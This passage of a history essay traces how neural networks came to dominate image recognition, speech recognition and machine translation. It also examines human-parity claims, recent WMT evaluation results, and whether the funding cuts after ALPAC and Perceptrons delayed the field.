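Recognizing digits is an easy test, and most computer vision specialists still designed their features by hand. The ImageNet contest was a much harder test. Entrants received about 1.2 million photographs from the web, each labelled with one of 1,000 categories, including many breeds of dog. A program could make five guesses for each new photograph, and it scored an error if none was right.

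Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012), in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, reported an error rate of 15.3 percent, compared with 26.2 percent for the next best entry, which combined several kinds of hand-designed features. They reached 15.3 percent by averaging the predictions of seven networks, two of which had trained on additional pictures. A single network had an error rate of about 18 percent, which would still have won easily.

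That network had eight layers of trainable weights, about 650,000 units and 60 million weights. Its first five layers were convolutional, meaning they applied the same small feature detectors all over the picture, as Le Cun's networks had. Most of its hidden units used max(0, a), a simpler function than the logistic curve. Its slope is 1 whenever the unit is on, so it doesn't shrink the error signal. To discourage memorising, the program randomly switched off half the units in two of the layers during training.

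Training took five to six days on two gaming graphics cards with three gigabytes of memory each. The program went through the 1.2 million photographs about 90 times, or more than 100 million presentations. Minsky had told Olazaran that backpropagation typically needed 100,000 repetitions and could not learn anything difficult. It could learn to solve a difficult problem with about a thousand times as many repetitions, which two cheap cards could run within a week.

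The ImageNet result is strong evidence against Papert's view that networks scale badly. The exclusive-or network in this section has nine adjustable numbers, NETtalk had about 18,000 weights and the ImageNet network had 60 million, and each handled a harder task than the one before. But the ImageNet result does not supply the theory that Minsky and Papert had asked for, because nobody could have calculated in advance that 60 million weights and 1.2 million pictures would be enough.

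Computer vision researchers switched to neural networks within about two years. In 2015 a Microsoft team won the ImageNet contest with an error rate of 3.6 percent, using networks of up to 152 layers. Shortcuts carried each block's input around the block and added it to the output, which gave the error signal a direct path back to earlier layers. Backpropagation remains the standard training method in 2026, including for the large language models that write text and computer code. Some of these models have hundreds of billions of weights or more.

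Hinton shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics with John Hopfield for work that made machine learning with neural networks possible. Artibrains' *Learning by Backpropagating Errors* describes backpropagation as central to Hinton's share, but the prize announcement focused on the Boltzmann machine, an earlier network with hidden units that he had developed with Sejnowski and David Ackley. The Boltzmann machine learned by a different method based on statistical physics and was much slower to train.

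## How neural networks took over speech and translation, and how well they work now

Bourlard and Morgan's method of putting a neural network inside a hidden Markov model succeeded about twenty years after they proposed it. Standard recognisers used mixtures of bell curves to estimate how well each slice of sound fitted each state of the model. Around 2009, Hinton's students in Toronto began replacing the bell curves with a network of several hidden layers, and Microsoft, IBM and Google soon did the same. As Huang and colleagues note, developers could keep the rest of the recogniser and everything they had learned about it over several decades.

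### A neural network inside the old recogniser

Microsoft's network for telephone conversations had seven hidden layers of 2,048 units each. It took in eleven successive slices of sound and had 9,304 outputs, one for each state of the hidden Markov model. Each output gives the probability of a state given the sound, but the hidden Markov model uses the probability of the sound given the state. By Bayes' rule, dividing each output by how common its state is ranks the states in the same order as that second probability would.

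Suppose the network gives silence a probability of 0.30 and the middle of the vowel in "pen" a probability of 0.10. If silence makes up 20 percent of the training recordings and that part of the vowel only 0.1 percent, dividing each probability by its share of the recordings gives 0.30/0.20 = 1.5 for silence and 0.10/0.001 = 100 for the vowel. The sound is therefore much better evidence for the vowel, even though the network gave silence a higher probability.

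In 2012 the four groups published a joint paper comparing the new acoustic models with the old ones. Each row of the table gives the error rates of both methods after training on the same recordings.

| Task | Hours of training | Old method | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone conversation (Switchboard) | 309 | 27.4% | 18.5% |
| Broadcast news | 50 | 18.8% | 17.5% |
| Bing voice search (whole sentences wrong) | 24 | 36.2% | 30.4% |
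| YouTube videos | 1,400 | 52.3% | 47.6% |

The network removed about a third of the errors in telephone conversation but only 7 percent of those in broadcast news. The telephone result was the most striking, because the older method had needed about 2,000 hours of recordings to reach an error rate of 18.6 percent. Progress on conversation had been slow for a decade, and changing one component reduced errors as much as training on six times as many recordings.

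### From sound straight to letters

These hybrid systems still needed a pronouncing dictionary and a separate language model. In 2006, Alex Graves and his colleagues in Switzerland had found a way to do without the dictionary. Their network outputs a letter or a blank for each slice of sound. The program merges repeated letters and then deletes the blanks, so "pp–e–nn", with a dash marking each blank, becomes "pen". A double letter needs a blank between the two letters, as in "in–n" for "inn".

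Nobody has to mark where each letter begins in the training recordings. With three slices of sound, "in" can be spelled five ways: "iin", "inn", "–in", "i–n" and "in–". The program adds up the probabilities of all five, and backpropagation adjusts the weights to raise the total. For both speech and translation, IBM had likewise added up the probabilities of every possible alignment.

Systems that learn the whole task from examples in this way are called end-to-end. In *The Future of Computational Linguistics*, Church and Liberman (2021) report that many researchers had come to prefer these systems, but the two worry about what happens when they fail. They quote a warning that neural text-to-speech systems make "embarrassing errors" that would be hard to fix. In the old recognisers, someone could correct a mispronounced name by editing the dictionary.

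### Translation through a single summary

In 2014, groups at Google and in Montreal published translation systems made of two connected networks. The first, the encoder, reads the source sentence one word at a time. After each word it updates a fixed-length list of numbers, which by the end summarizes the sentence. The second, the decoder, starts from this summary and writes the translation one word at a time, taking into account the words it has already written.

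The summary is the same size whether the sentence has five words or fifty. Information about early words can also be lost, because the network updates the summary after every later word, and during training the error signal has to pass back through all those updates. Kyunghyun Cho and his colleagues in Montreal found that their translations got rapidly worse as sentences got longer. Google's system translated long sentences better, but it was much larger, and it read the source backwards to bring the first words closer to the start of the translation.

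Dzmitry Bahdanau, Cho and Yoshua Bengio solved the problem by keeping a separate list of numbers, or vector, for every source word. In their method, called attention, the decoder calculates how relevant every source word is before it writes each word, then takes a weighted average of the source words' vectors.

Suppose a system is translating "the pen leaked" into French and has written "la". Its decoder's state is the vector (0, 1), though real vectors have hundreds of numbers or more. The system scores each source word by multiplying the word's vector by the decoder's, number by number, and adding the results. It then raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of them all to get weights that add up to 1.

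| Source word | Vector | Score | e to the score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | (1, 0) | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 |
| pen | (0, 2) | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 |
| leaked | (1, 1) | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 |

The weighted average is 0.09 × (1, 0) + 0.67 × (0, 2) + 0.24 × (1, 1), or (0.33, 1.58). It comes mostly from "pen", so the decoder can write "plume". The decoder's state then changes, perhaps to (2, 1), which raises the weight of "leaked" to 0.58. The weights serve much the same purpose as IBM's word alignments, except that one French word can depend on several English words. The network learns which words belong together through backpropagation, from the same pairs of sentences, without anyone labeling the matches.

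Bahdanau and his co-authors used a small network to calculate the attention scores, and the simpler multiplication came into use soon afterwards. On a test of English-French news, their system got a BLEU score of 26.8 out of 100 with attention, compared with 17.8 for the same design without it, and its BLEU scores did not fall on sentences of fifty words or more. A phrase-based system still did better, with 33.3. Most of the remaining gap came from words outside the networks' vocabulary of 30,000. On sentences without such words, the system with attention scored 34.2 and the phrase-based system 35.6.

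### What the Transformer changed

In 2017 a group at Google removed the step-by-step reading altogether. In their design, the Transformer, every word in a sentence attends to every other word in it, as well as the decoder attending to the source. Each word produces three vectors: a query q, a key k and a value v. The weight that one word gives another depends on

q · k / √d,

where q comes from the first word, k from the second, and d is the number of entries in each. Dividing by √d stops the scores from growing too large. The word's new vector is the weighted average of the values. Several sets of these calculations run side by side, and the network repeats the process in layer after layer.

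In the sentence "The box was in the pen", the vector for "pen" can thus include information from "box" and "in" before the decoder chooses a French word. The network doesn't have to finish reading one word before it starts the next, so a graphics processor can work on all the words of a training sentence at once. The network needs extra numbers to mark each word's position, because otherwise it couldn't tell a sentence from the same words in another order. It also has to compare every pair of words, so a thousand-word text requires a million comparisons per layer.

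The group's larger model trained for three and a half days on eight graphics processors. It beat every earlier English-German system on a standard test by more than two BLEU points.

### Google's switch in 2016

Google Translate had already begun to switch to neural networks, with an older design that read word by word and used attention. The switch started with Chinese to English in September 2016. Before the launch, Google took 500 sentences per language pair from Wikipedia and news sites and asked people who knew both languages to rate the translations from 0 to 6.

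| | Phrase-based | Neural | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Spanish | 4.89 | 5.43 | 5.50 |
| English to French | 4.93 | 5.30 | 5.50 |
| Chinese to English | 3.69 | 4.26 | 4.64 |

For Chinese, the neural system closed 60 percent of the gap in ratings between Google's old system and human translators, and for Spanish it closed nearly 90 percent. Google announced that the new system cut translation errors by an average of 60 percent, but the ratings don't quite show that, because they weren't counts of errors. This was still a very large gain for a single change. However, Google described the test material as isolated, simple sentences, so the result is little evidence of how well the system translated whole articles.

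### The claim of human parity in speech

In October 2016, Microsoft claimed that its recogniser had reached human parity in conversational speech. The test used telephone calls that the US government's standards institute had recorded for its evaluation in 2000. One part came from Switchboard and the other from CallHome, in which friends and relatives talk about whatever they like.

To measure human performance, Microsoft sent the recordings through its ordinary transcription service. One professional typed what was said, and a second listened again and corrected the text. Neither knew that their work would be compared with a machine's. They got 5.9 percent of the words wrong on Switchboard and 11.3 percent on CallHome, while the machine got 5.8 and 11.0 percent wrong.

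IBM repeated the human half of the test a few months later with another transcription company and more rounds of checking. Its best transcriber got 5.1 percent wrong on Switchboard and 6.8 percent on CallHome, while IBM's own recogniser got 5.5 and 10.3 percent wrong. In 1997 Lippmann had put the human error rate on Switchboard at about 4 percent. Speech recognisers had therefore matched professionals doing routine work, but not people who took more care.

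In 2017 Microsoft reduced its Switchboard error rate to 5.1 percent, equal to the human error rate IBM had measured. The claim that machines had matched humans is about right for that collection, but Microsoft's system had trained on many similar calls, and most of the Switchboard test speakers were also in its training recordings. The family calls are a fairer test, and on those the careful human transcriber made a third fewer errors than IBM's machine.

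### The claim of human parity in translation

Microsoft made a similar claim for Chinese-English news translation in March 2018. Bilingual crowd workers saw one Chinese sentence at a time, without the rest of the article, and scored from 0 to 100 how well a translation conveyed its meaning. Microsoft defined parity as no statistically significant difference between the machine's scores and those of professional human translations, and its best systems met this standard.

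Samuel Läubli, Rico Sennrich and Martin Volk retested the same translations with professional translators as judges. The judges compared the machine and human versions of both single sentences and whole articles.

| | Preferred machine | No preference | Preferred human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning, single sentences | 50% | 9% | 41% |
| Meaning, whole articles | 37% | 11% | 52% |
| Fluency, single sentences | 32% | 17% | 51% |
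| Fluency, whole articles | 22% | 29% | 50% |

When the professional judges compared the meaning of single sentences, they had no significant preference between the human and machine translations, which agrees with Microsoft's result. But they clearly preferred the human translations when they saw whole articles. A system that translates each sentence separately may give the same person or company two different names, and a judge who sees only one sentence can't notice. The judges preferred the English in the human translations even when they saw single sentences. Microsoft's test had not measured the quality of the English separately.

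Antonio Toral and three colleagues found another problem. About half of the "Chinese" sentences were translations of English articles, made for the test. Translated text tends to be simpler and is easier to turn back into English. When Toral's group used only articles originally written in Chinese, the human translations were significantly better than the machine's. Microsoft had reported its test accurately, but the conditions favoured its system.

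### Machines against human translators since 2022

Professional human translations have since lost their lead in many languages. The annual Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) now gives systems whole documents and includes the human translation among the entries. Kim, Park and Kim (2026) analysed its most detailed evaluations, in which annotators mark every error, in *REBEAL*. The human translation came first in five of the six language pairs from 2022 and 2023, but in none of the three from 2024. Annotators found errors in 19 to 87 percent of the human-translated segments, depending on the language pair.

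The 2025 contest was much larger. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that 60 systems took part and that the organisers chose texts for their difficulty. For most languages, annotators marked errors and then gave each segment a score from 0 to 100. The table shows some results for translation from English.

| Target language | Best machine | Human translation |
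|---|---|---|
| Russian | 83.4 | 70.5 |
| Chinese | 88.4 | 82.1 |
| Czech | 88.7 | 84.5 |
| Egyptian Arabic | 77.0 | 78.5 |
| Japanese | 85.8 | 89.2 |
| Estonian | 78.8 | 83.1 |
| Icelandic | 77.6 | 87.5 |
| Maasai | 9.8 | 9.6 |

Scores in different rows aren't comparable because different people gave them. Human translation came first or tied for first in six of the 15 language pairs that included it, and at least one machine beat it in the other nine. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose language model, was the best machine or tied for best in 14 of 16 pairs.

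"Human translation" here means competent professional work at ordinary speed. Kocmi and colleagues note that it doesn't get the checking that a sworn translation or a published novel would, and that the annotators may have preferred the machines' style. The judging was also uneven. A single annotator scored all the Czech translations, and English-Czech is one of the language pairs in which the machines beat the human translators.

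Evaluation results depend heavily on the judges' skill and the time they take. For *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2026) had 13 professional translators and linguists reassess English-Russian translations from the 2024 contest. The reassessors spent a median of more than six minutes on each segment, compared with 34 seconds in the original evaluation, and found seven times as many errors. The human translation and the best machine translation scored practically the same for overall quality, at 83.9 points each. The machine made fewer or milder errors, and Popov and colleagues conclude that the best systems may have overtaken people in accuracy while still lagging in fluency.

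IBM's Candide had the opposite strengths in 1993. Most of Popov's co-authors work for Yandex, whose system came fifth on overall quality, so they had no obvious reason to favor the winner. The result covers one language pair and models that are now two years old.

### How the newest translation systems work

Most entries at WMT25 used large language models, which are Transformers that learn from huge amounts of text in many languages and can follow written instructions, such as a request to translate a text. In *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026) had a model produce a series of translations of each segment, each intended to improve on the last. Language models then compared these translations in pairs, and the team submitted the one that won the most comparisons.

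The task had changed a lot by the 2026 contest. WMT (2026) planned to give entrants instructions about tone, terminology or file format, and to count ignoring them as an error. It encouraged its human translators to start from machine output, and planned to provide no human translation for many language pairs. The older methods haven't quite died out, though. Machine Translate's *WMT26*, the conference programme, lists an entry for Northern Sámi built from dictionaries and hand-written rules.

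Tencent's *Hy-MT3* (2026) compares dozens of current models. Two language models scored the translations from 0 to 100. On most of the languages in the WMT26 contest, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored 89.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 89.2. Microsoft's dedicated translation service scored 66.5, though part of that gap may be because the contest included instructions, which an ordinary translation service can't accept.

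DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which was also one of the two judges, got the highest overall score. Claude Opus 5.5 came first when Tencent used a different automatic judge, so small differences in such tables are not reliable.

A system can also get high automatic scores because it was trained to suit the measures. In 2025, Tencent's earlier entry ranked first by automatic measures in every language pair but one, but did considerably worse with human judges. Kocmi and colleagues suggest that this happened because two such measures had guided its training. Developers had made the same mistake with BLEU twenty years earlier.

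Faithfulness is still a problem in ordinary use. Tencent examined 5,000 of its previous model's translations of real-world material and found that 21 percent omitted or added something. The new model cuts that share by 74 percent, to about 5.5 percent.

### Languages with little text

Every system in the 2025 contest failed at Maasai, a language of Kenya and Tanzania, and many wrote Swahili instead. But the human translation scored less than 10 out of 100 too, and the four annotators hardly agreed, so the evaluation may have been faulty. The Egyptian Arabic results are easier to interpret. The human translation and GPT-4.1 scored nearly the same, but several systems scored below 4, and systems tended to write the standard Arabic of newspapers instead of Egyptian Arabic.

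Kanojia, Lo and colleagues (*In the Blind*, 2026) ran into the same problem when they had seven models translate the documents for the 2026 contest and used automatic quality scores to pick the best version of each. For Kazakh, the top-scoring version was in the wrong language for 54 of 198 documents, and 51 of those were in Russian. For Belarusian, this happened 63 times, mostly with Ukrainian. The scoring programs rewarded fluent text with the right meaning and did not check which language it was in. Subtracting points for the wrong language solved the problem.

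The newest models do much better on many less common languages. Tencent tested translation between English and 64 of these languages in both directions, and the best models scored above 93, nearly as high as on major languages. But the sentences come from a public test set from 2022, which the models may have seen in training. For translation between Mandarin and a group of languages that includes Tibetan and Uyghur, the first pair of judges gave GPT-6.1 Sol 92 points and the other judge gave it 72. Without human ratings, it is hard to tell how good these translations are.

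Some systems cover far more languages. *The Constitution Speaks Nheengatu* (2026), a paper about translation for an Amazonian language, cites a system called Omnilingual MT that covers 1,600. In November 2025, Meta released a speech recogniser for more than 1,600 languages and reported that it got fewer than 10 percent of characters wrong in 78 percent of them. A transcript with 10 percent of its characters wrong would still need a lot of correction. If errors fell independently, 41 percent of five-letter words would contain at least one, though in practice errors cluster, so fewer words are affected.

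### Speech recognition now

OpenAI's Whisper, released in 2022, is a Transformer that takes in sound and writes text the same way a translation system does. It learned from 680,000 hours of transcribed recordings from the web, more than 2,000 times as much as the 2012 Switchboard network used. Many developers have since adopted the same design or attached a speech encoder to a large language model.

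NVIDIA's Canary-Qwen is a recogniser of the second kind. In the summer of 2025 it led the Open ASR Leaderboard, a public ranking of speech recognisers, with an average word error rate of 5.6 percent over eight English test sets. Its error rate was 1.6 percent for clearly read audiobooks but about 10 percent for meetings and for companies' calls with investors. Newer systems include Meta's Muse Voice Transcribe, from September 2026. Stasimioti (2026), in *Meta Latest Lab With Real-Time Multilingual Transcription*, says it learned from more than 70 languages.

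Noise is still a problem. When NVIDIA added a steady hiss to the audiobook test, Canary-Qwen got 2.4 percent of the words wrong with the voice ten times as powerful as the noise, 9.8 percent with the two equally powerful, and 30.6 percent with the noise about three times as powerful as the voice.

Accuracy also depends on the speaker's accent and dialect. In 2020 Allison Koenecke and her colleagues tested speech recognisers from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with Americans. The average word error rate was 35 percent for Black speakers and 19 percent for white speakers. All five systems have changed a great deal since then, so this measurement of the gap is out of date.

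A newer fault of end-to-end recognisers is that they sometimes produce fluent sentences that nobody said. The decoder uses the audio but also predicts likely text, and it may keep producing text when there is little speech to transcribe. In 2024 Koenecke's group reported that about 1 percent of Whisper's transcripts in their test contained invented phrases, and that this was more likely for speakers with longer pauses. The organisers of WMT25 used Whisper to transcribe videos for their contest and had to fall back on an older version when the newest one produced invented text.

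Mistakes in transcripts carry over into translation. Spoken material got the lowest scores at WMT25, where many entrants relied on transcripts although they could use the original recordings. The best English-Estonian system scored 96.8 on a short story and 71.0 on speech.

### The box in the pen again

Published tests have examined both difficulties in Bar-Hillel's sentence, the ambiguous word and the need to know how big things are.

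In 2022 Niccolò Campolungo and his colleagues tested translation systems on sentences with ambiguous words and found them strongly biased towards the most common meaning, the error Bar-Hillel expected with the word "pen". A year later, Vivek Iyer and his colleagues gave similar sentences to large language models. With suitable examples or extra training, the models matched or beat the best dedicated translation systems in four of five languages.

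Translating "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big" into French requires reasoning about the sizes of objects. The translator has to write *il* if "it" is the trophy and *elle* if "it" is the suitcase. Changing "big" to "small" changes the correct pronoun but not the grammar of the sentence. In 2021 Denis Emelin and Sennrich tested neural translation systems on sentences of this type in German, French and Russian, and the systems did little better than guessing. Bar-Hillel's problem thus remained four years after the Transformer and three years after the first claim of human parity in translation.

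Large language models are much better at it, at least in English. In 2023, GPT-4 correctly answered 87.5 percent of the questions in WinoGrande, a collection of such puzzles, while people get about 94 percent right. WinoGrande tests choosing the right noun, not translation, but a model that can identify which object is too big has the information that Bar-Hillel thought a machine would lack. It learned this from text, without anyone writing the "universal encyclopedia" he had ruled out.

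## What the loss of support stopped and whether it delayed success

American support for machine translation had begun to shrink before ALPAC reported. Hutchins lists projects at the universities of Washington and Michigan that ended in 1962, and one at Harvard that ended in 1964. The Georgetown group behind the 1954 demonstration received no money after 1963. The report of November 1966 can't have caused these losses, though it made starting again much harder.

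### What funders did after ALPAC

The National Science Foundation followed the committee's advice closely. According to Titus, by March 1967 the foundation's information office had dropped all direct support for machine translation and taken on improving existing translation practice, with machine aids where they were practical. The foundation moved computational linguistics to its social sciences division, which renewed a project at the University of Pennsylvania for two years and expected new proposals. But Titus mentions no commitment close to the $2.5 to 3 million a year that Pierce had wanted for the field.

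The Air Force, which had supplied almost half of the government's money, barely changed its programme at first. It was still paying for work at Bunker-Ramo, IBM, RAND, the University of Texas and Informatics. But its officials complained that articles in trade magazines had created a "climate of opinion" that made the work hard to justify to their superiors. The Navy was considering cuts, but it might have made them anyway, because Congress was pressing it to do less research of every kind.

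Some readers thought the ALPAC report was blunter than it was. Nelson (1967) described it as dismissing machine translation for having little present or future value, whereas the committee had said that no useful system could be predicted and that research should continue as science. Hutchins writes that an interest in machine translation became "almost shameful". As late as 1984, researchers held a conference panel on when the next ALPAC report might come.

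Machine translation did eventually lose its American government funding. Rudolph Troike, who directed the Center for Applied Linguistics in Washington, blamed the ALPAC report for the "virtual elimination" of government support in *The Future of MT* (Troike, 1976). Slocum (1985) found no American government funding, at a time when Japan and the European governments were subsidising the field heavily. ALPAC had listed experiments in translation among the topics worth supporting, so funders cut much more than it advised. The cuts took several years, however, and during that time the Mansfield Amendment of 1969 restricted the Defense Department to research of direct military use. The report is therefore probably responsible for most of the damage to the field's reputation but for a smaller share of the damage to its budget.

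### Neural networks before and after the book

Neural network research was also in trouble before its best-known critique, *Perceptrons*, appeared in 1969. Olazaran, who interviewed many of the people involved, dates the crisis to about 1965. Two of the three main American groups had given up by the time the book came out.

Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford had a good rule for training one layer of weights but could not extend it to two. "I couldn't imagine anything to do it," Widrow recalled. The same rule worked well outside neural networks. It could make an antenna reject a jamming signal, and engineers at Bell Labs used it to cancel echoes on long-distance telephone lines. Widrow moved into that work and in 1986 won a major prize for contributions to telecommunications.

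Charles Rosen's group at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) ran into the same problem with hidden layers, and its funding ran out in 1966. The group switched to symbolic AI, which builds intelligent programs from explicit symbols and rules. It hired Bertram Raphael, a former student of Minsky, to teach it LISP, the field's main programming language, and then built a robot called Shakey. The switch did not protect the group for long. The National Academies report that the defence research agency moved money out of robotics in the 1970s, which hurt SRI in particular.

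Rosenblatt kept working at Cornell on a perceptron called Tobermory, which he hoped would see, hear and speak. He died in a boating accident in July 1971, on his 43rd birthday. A Cornell colleague said at a memorial that Rosenblatt had once received hundreds of thousands of dollars a year in grants, and that after the Mansfield Amendment the money had "melted like summer snow". Marvin Denicoff of the Office of Naval Research remembered smaller sums. He told Olazaran that his office could offer $40,000 or $50,000, while ARPA could offer hundreds of thousands or even millions, and Rosenblatt never got any of ARPA's money.

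ARPA was funding symbolic AI, including Minsky's laboratory, so researchers in symbolic AI and neural networks were competing for the same sponsor's money. Papert later admitted that he and Minsky had written *Perceptrons* partly because they thought research on neural networks was wasting funds and effort. That motive is a reason to read their opinions with some suspicion, but it doesn't affect whether their theorems are correct.

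Minsky said in 1981 that there had been several thousand papers on perceptrons up to 1969, but that the book "put a stop to those". By then many people believed that he and Papert had proved neural networks to be a dead end. Olazaran (1996), in *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, calls this the "official history". He argues that it took hold because symbolic AI was becoming an established discipline and needed to justify its claim on resources. He also argues that researchers rewrote this history when neural networks revived in the 1980s.

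Olazaran's dates are convincing, but Minsky may still bear some of the blame. His objections had circulated since the late 1950s, he had been a consultant to SRI, and Rosen complained that Minsky had "knocked the hell out of our perceptron business". Olazaran goes too far, though, in claiming that the critics' case was intrinsically no stronger than the defence and that the dispute ended because one side had more allies. Widrow and Rosen wanted neural networks to succeed and had the money to try for several years. They stopped largely because they couldn't train a second layer, a technical failure that didn't depend on who had more allies.

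### Growth in AI as a whole

The historian Thomas Haigh argued in Communications of the ACM that the 1970s brought no general collapse of interest and funding of the kind now called an "AI winter". His best evidence is that the AI interest group's membership nearly tripled between 1973 and 1978. It had already doubled between 1969 and 1973, so it grew more than fivefold in nine years, while the parent society grew by less than 50%. The phrase "artificial intelligence" also became steadily more common in books during the 1970s.

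Haigh's figures count members, and joining costs little, so they don't measure how much money anyone had. He allows that a few famous laboratories may have suffered and that their researchers went on to write most of the memoirs. Even at those laboratories, the damage may have been modest. According to the National Academies, defence money for AI at Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford did not fall much, although sponsors asked for more reports and more tangible results.

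This is consistent with a decline in the three fields. Speech recognition belonged largely to acoustics and electrical engineering, and translation to linguistics, so either could have collapsed without much effect on the interest group's numbers. The growth of AI was part of the decline in neural networks, because Rosen's group moved from neural networks to AI when it took up LISP.

### What continued

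Slocum (1984) notes that government agencies kept using machine translation because they had no other way to get information from Russian sources so quickly. SYSTRAN, the most successful system, had an unpromising start. Hutchins identifies one of its forerunners as a program from Computer Concepts, which Peter Toma set up after leaving Georgetown in 1962. ALPAC had quoted that program's output for its "sea SVINKI". According to Hutchins (2014), the Air Force installed SYSTRAN in 1970 and the Commission of the European Communities did so in 1976.

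Research also continued in some places. Wayne State University in Detroit worked on translation until 1972. The University of Texas continued until 1975 and started again in 1978 with money from the German company Siemens. In Canada, a group at Montreal produced METEO, which began translating weather reports in 1976. Weather reports use few words and few kinds of sentence, so METEO could avoid most of the ambiguities that the general systems had been unable to resolve.

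Neural network research retreated towards psychology and the study of the brain. Olazaran names Stephen Grossberg in the United States, Shun-ichi Amari and Kunihiko Fukushima in Japan, and Teuvo Kohonen in Finland among those who continued the work. Grossberg and Kohonen studied networks that find patterns without labelled examples. Kohonen and others also built associative memories, which retrieve a whole stored pattern when given a part of it. The research declined less in Europe than in America. James Lighthill's 1973 report for Britain's Science Research Council became notorious for its attack on AI, but in it he approved of computer models of the nervous system and gave them as much space as symbolic AI.

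These researchers were scattered, and some felt unwelcome. Grossberg, who taught at MIT from 1967 to 1975, later complained of Minsky and Papert's "intellectual indifference and political hostility".

Bell Labs resumed work on speech recognition after a few years, and IBM's group worked throughout the eight years or so between ARPA's two programmes. When the Bakers joined IBM in 1975, it was one of the very few places working on continuous speech with a large vocabulary.

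### Whether money was the limit

R. Ross Macdonald, who ran the Georgetown project, told Titus in 1967 that freely usable machine translation could be four or five years away if a group as advanced as his received $150,000 a year. He expected much of the improvement to come from new computers that could store whole groups of words in their dictionaries. Nobody provided the money, so his estimate was never tested.

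Troike disagreed about the effect of the cut, even though he was calling for a new programme and had reason to present the cut as a disaster. He called it "timely" because the existing projects had largely used up what the computers and linguistics of the 1960s could offer. By 1976 he thought both had advanced enough for a fresh attempt, and he regretted that a project at Berkeley had just lost its funds. On his account, the cut did little harm at first but more as the years went by.

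A rough calculation shows how much the computers of the time would have limited the methods that later worked. Suppose a large machine of about 1970 could do a million multiplications a second, with the accompanying additions, and had a few megabytes of fast memory. The table compares this machine with three later systems.

| System | Multiplications or similar steps | Time on the 1970 machine | Memory needed |
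|---|---|---|---|
| NETtalk, late 1980s | 14 billion | Under 4 hours | Under 0.1 megabytes |
| IBM's translation Model 1, on the 1993 training text | 27 billion | 7.5 hours | Nearly 100 megabytes |
| ImageNet network, 2012 | At least 19 million billion | Over 600 years | 240 megabytes |

The NETtalk figure assumes 50 passes through 5,000 letters, with three multiplications per letter for each of the 18,000 weights. The real run took about twelve hours, so the estimate is roughly the right size. The Model 1 figure assumes 20-word sentences, so each sentence pair needs 20 × 21 = 420 translation probabilities, with three steps for each. The program repeats this for 1.78 million pairs in each of twelve rounds. The later IBM models needed more computation. The ImageNet figure assumes three multiplications for each of 60 million weights every time a picture is presented, with 108 million presentations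 in total. It is far too low, because the convolutional layers reuse their weights many times on each picture.

Computing power therefore did not rule out a network like NETtalk in 1970. Papert had made the same point about the smaller demonstrations of 1986. Researchers in 1970 lacked a known method for training the hidden layer.

No plausible research budget would have made it possible to train the ImageNet network. The fastest scientific computers of the time might have managed ten million multiplications a second, and at that speed training would still have taken more than 60 years. A commenter on *The Perceptron Controversy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, concludes that special circuits for neural networks would have needed an unaffordable amount of silicon. Olazaran quotes a 1987 estimate that the cost of computing had been falling tenfold every five years. At that rate, a machine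 of the same price could have cut the training time from 600 years to a week in the early 1990s at the earliest. Even then, the web was too small to supply a million photographs.

A computer in 1970 could have done the arithmetic for translation, but its memory was too small to hold the probabilities. A programmer could have kept them on disc or tape and sorted them between rounds, which would have made each round many times slower but perhaps still feasible.

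Getting the text was harder because large parallel corpora were not yet available and somebody would have had to type one. At 20 words a sentence and six keystrokes a word, IBM's 1.78 million sentence pairs come to about 430 million keystrokes. A typist typing 8,000 an hour would have needed 27 years, so 27 typists could have done it in one. At $5 an hour each, they would have cost around $270,000, before proofreading. ALPAC's figures imply that the government had been spending about $2 million a year on machine translation and related work, so it could have paid for the typing if anyone had seen a reason to.

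A statistical translation project in the 1970s would not have achieved much for the money at first. Such a project was conceivable, because Baum's training method for hidden Markov models existed by the late 1960s, but in 1993 IBM's statistical system, Candide, was still no better overall than SYSTRAN. Even a very well managed programme in the 1970s might have produced only a second system about as good as SYSTRAN, which the Air Force already had. The improvements that made statistical translation clearly better came later and used more text and more computing.

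The Bakers' speech recognition program at IBM needed about an hour per sentence on a System/370, a line of computers that IBM introduced in 1970. If the sentence took four seconds to say, the program was 900 times too slow for live use. At a tenfold improvement in speed every five years, closing that gap would take about 15 years, from the late 1970s to the early 1990s. Lack of money can't explain the wait, because IBM was one of the richest companies in the world and had never stopped paying for the work.

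Funding still affected how quickly people found methods that needed less computing power. In 1990 the Bakers' company, Dragon Systems, demonstrated continuous recognition of 5,000 words on a personal computer, a far cheaper machine than a System/370. Faster chips alone would not have made that possible so soon. Government research contracts had helped Dragon survive its early years, and from 1986 DARPA gave it a series of contracts to work on this problem.

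### Places where support continued

The countries that kept funding machine translation after the American cut were the first to build some useful systems, but they did not find the methods that later took over, which suggests that the cut did not seriously delay the field. METEO, one of those systems, is a good example of what an American group might have built with steady funding. *The Evolution of Machine Translation Systems* (Hutchins, 1982) describes what researchers mostly tried in the decade after ALPAC. Some converted each sentence into a representation meant to be independent of any language, while others used a separate set of rules to transfer the structure of one language into that of another. Both approaches depended on people writing rules. The statistical method came from IBM's speech group in New York, when the American government was funding no translation research.

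This suggests, but doesn't prove, that another twenty years of American grants would mostly have funded more work on rules. The United States had more computers and more money than Canada or France, and someone in a larger field might have tried statistics in 1975. The foreign programmes were also not independent experiments, since researchers everywhere read the same papers and had the same low opinion of statistics.

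IBM offers a similar comparison for speech. Its group had steady support and the right general method from 1972, but it took until 1984 to recognise 5,000 words in real time with pauses between them. This is good evidence that continuous funding would not have produced dictation software in the 1970s. The weakness of this comparison is that IBM worked largely alone. When DARPA paid several laboratories to compete on shared recordings from 1986, error rates fell fivefold in five years. Faster computers and the spread of hidden Markov models after 1980 contributed to that, so funding was not the only cause. But such a competition could have started several years earlier, and I expect the gap in ARPA's support delayed the field by some of those years.

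Research on neural networks continued in Europe and Japan without American defence money, but this was not enough to produce a widely used way to train hidden layers. The researchers there worked mostly on memory and unsupervised learning. Because there were only a few of them, their results are weak evidence of what a well-funded field would have done.
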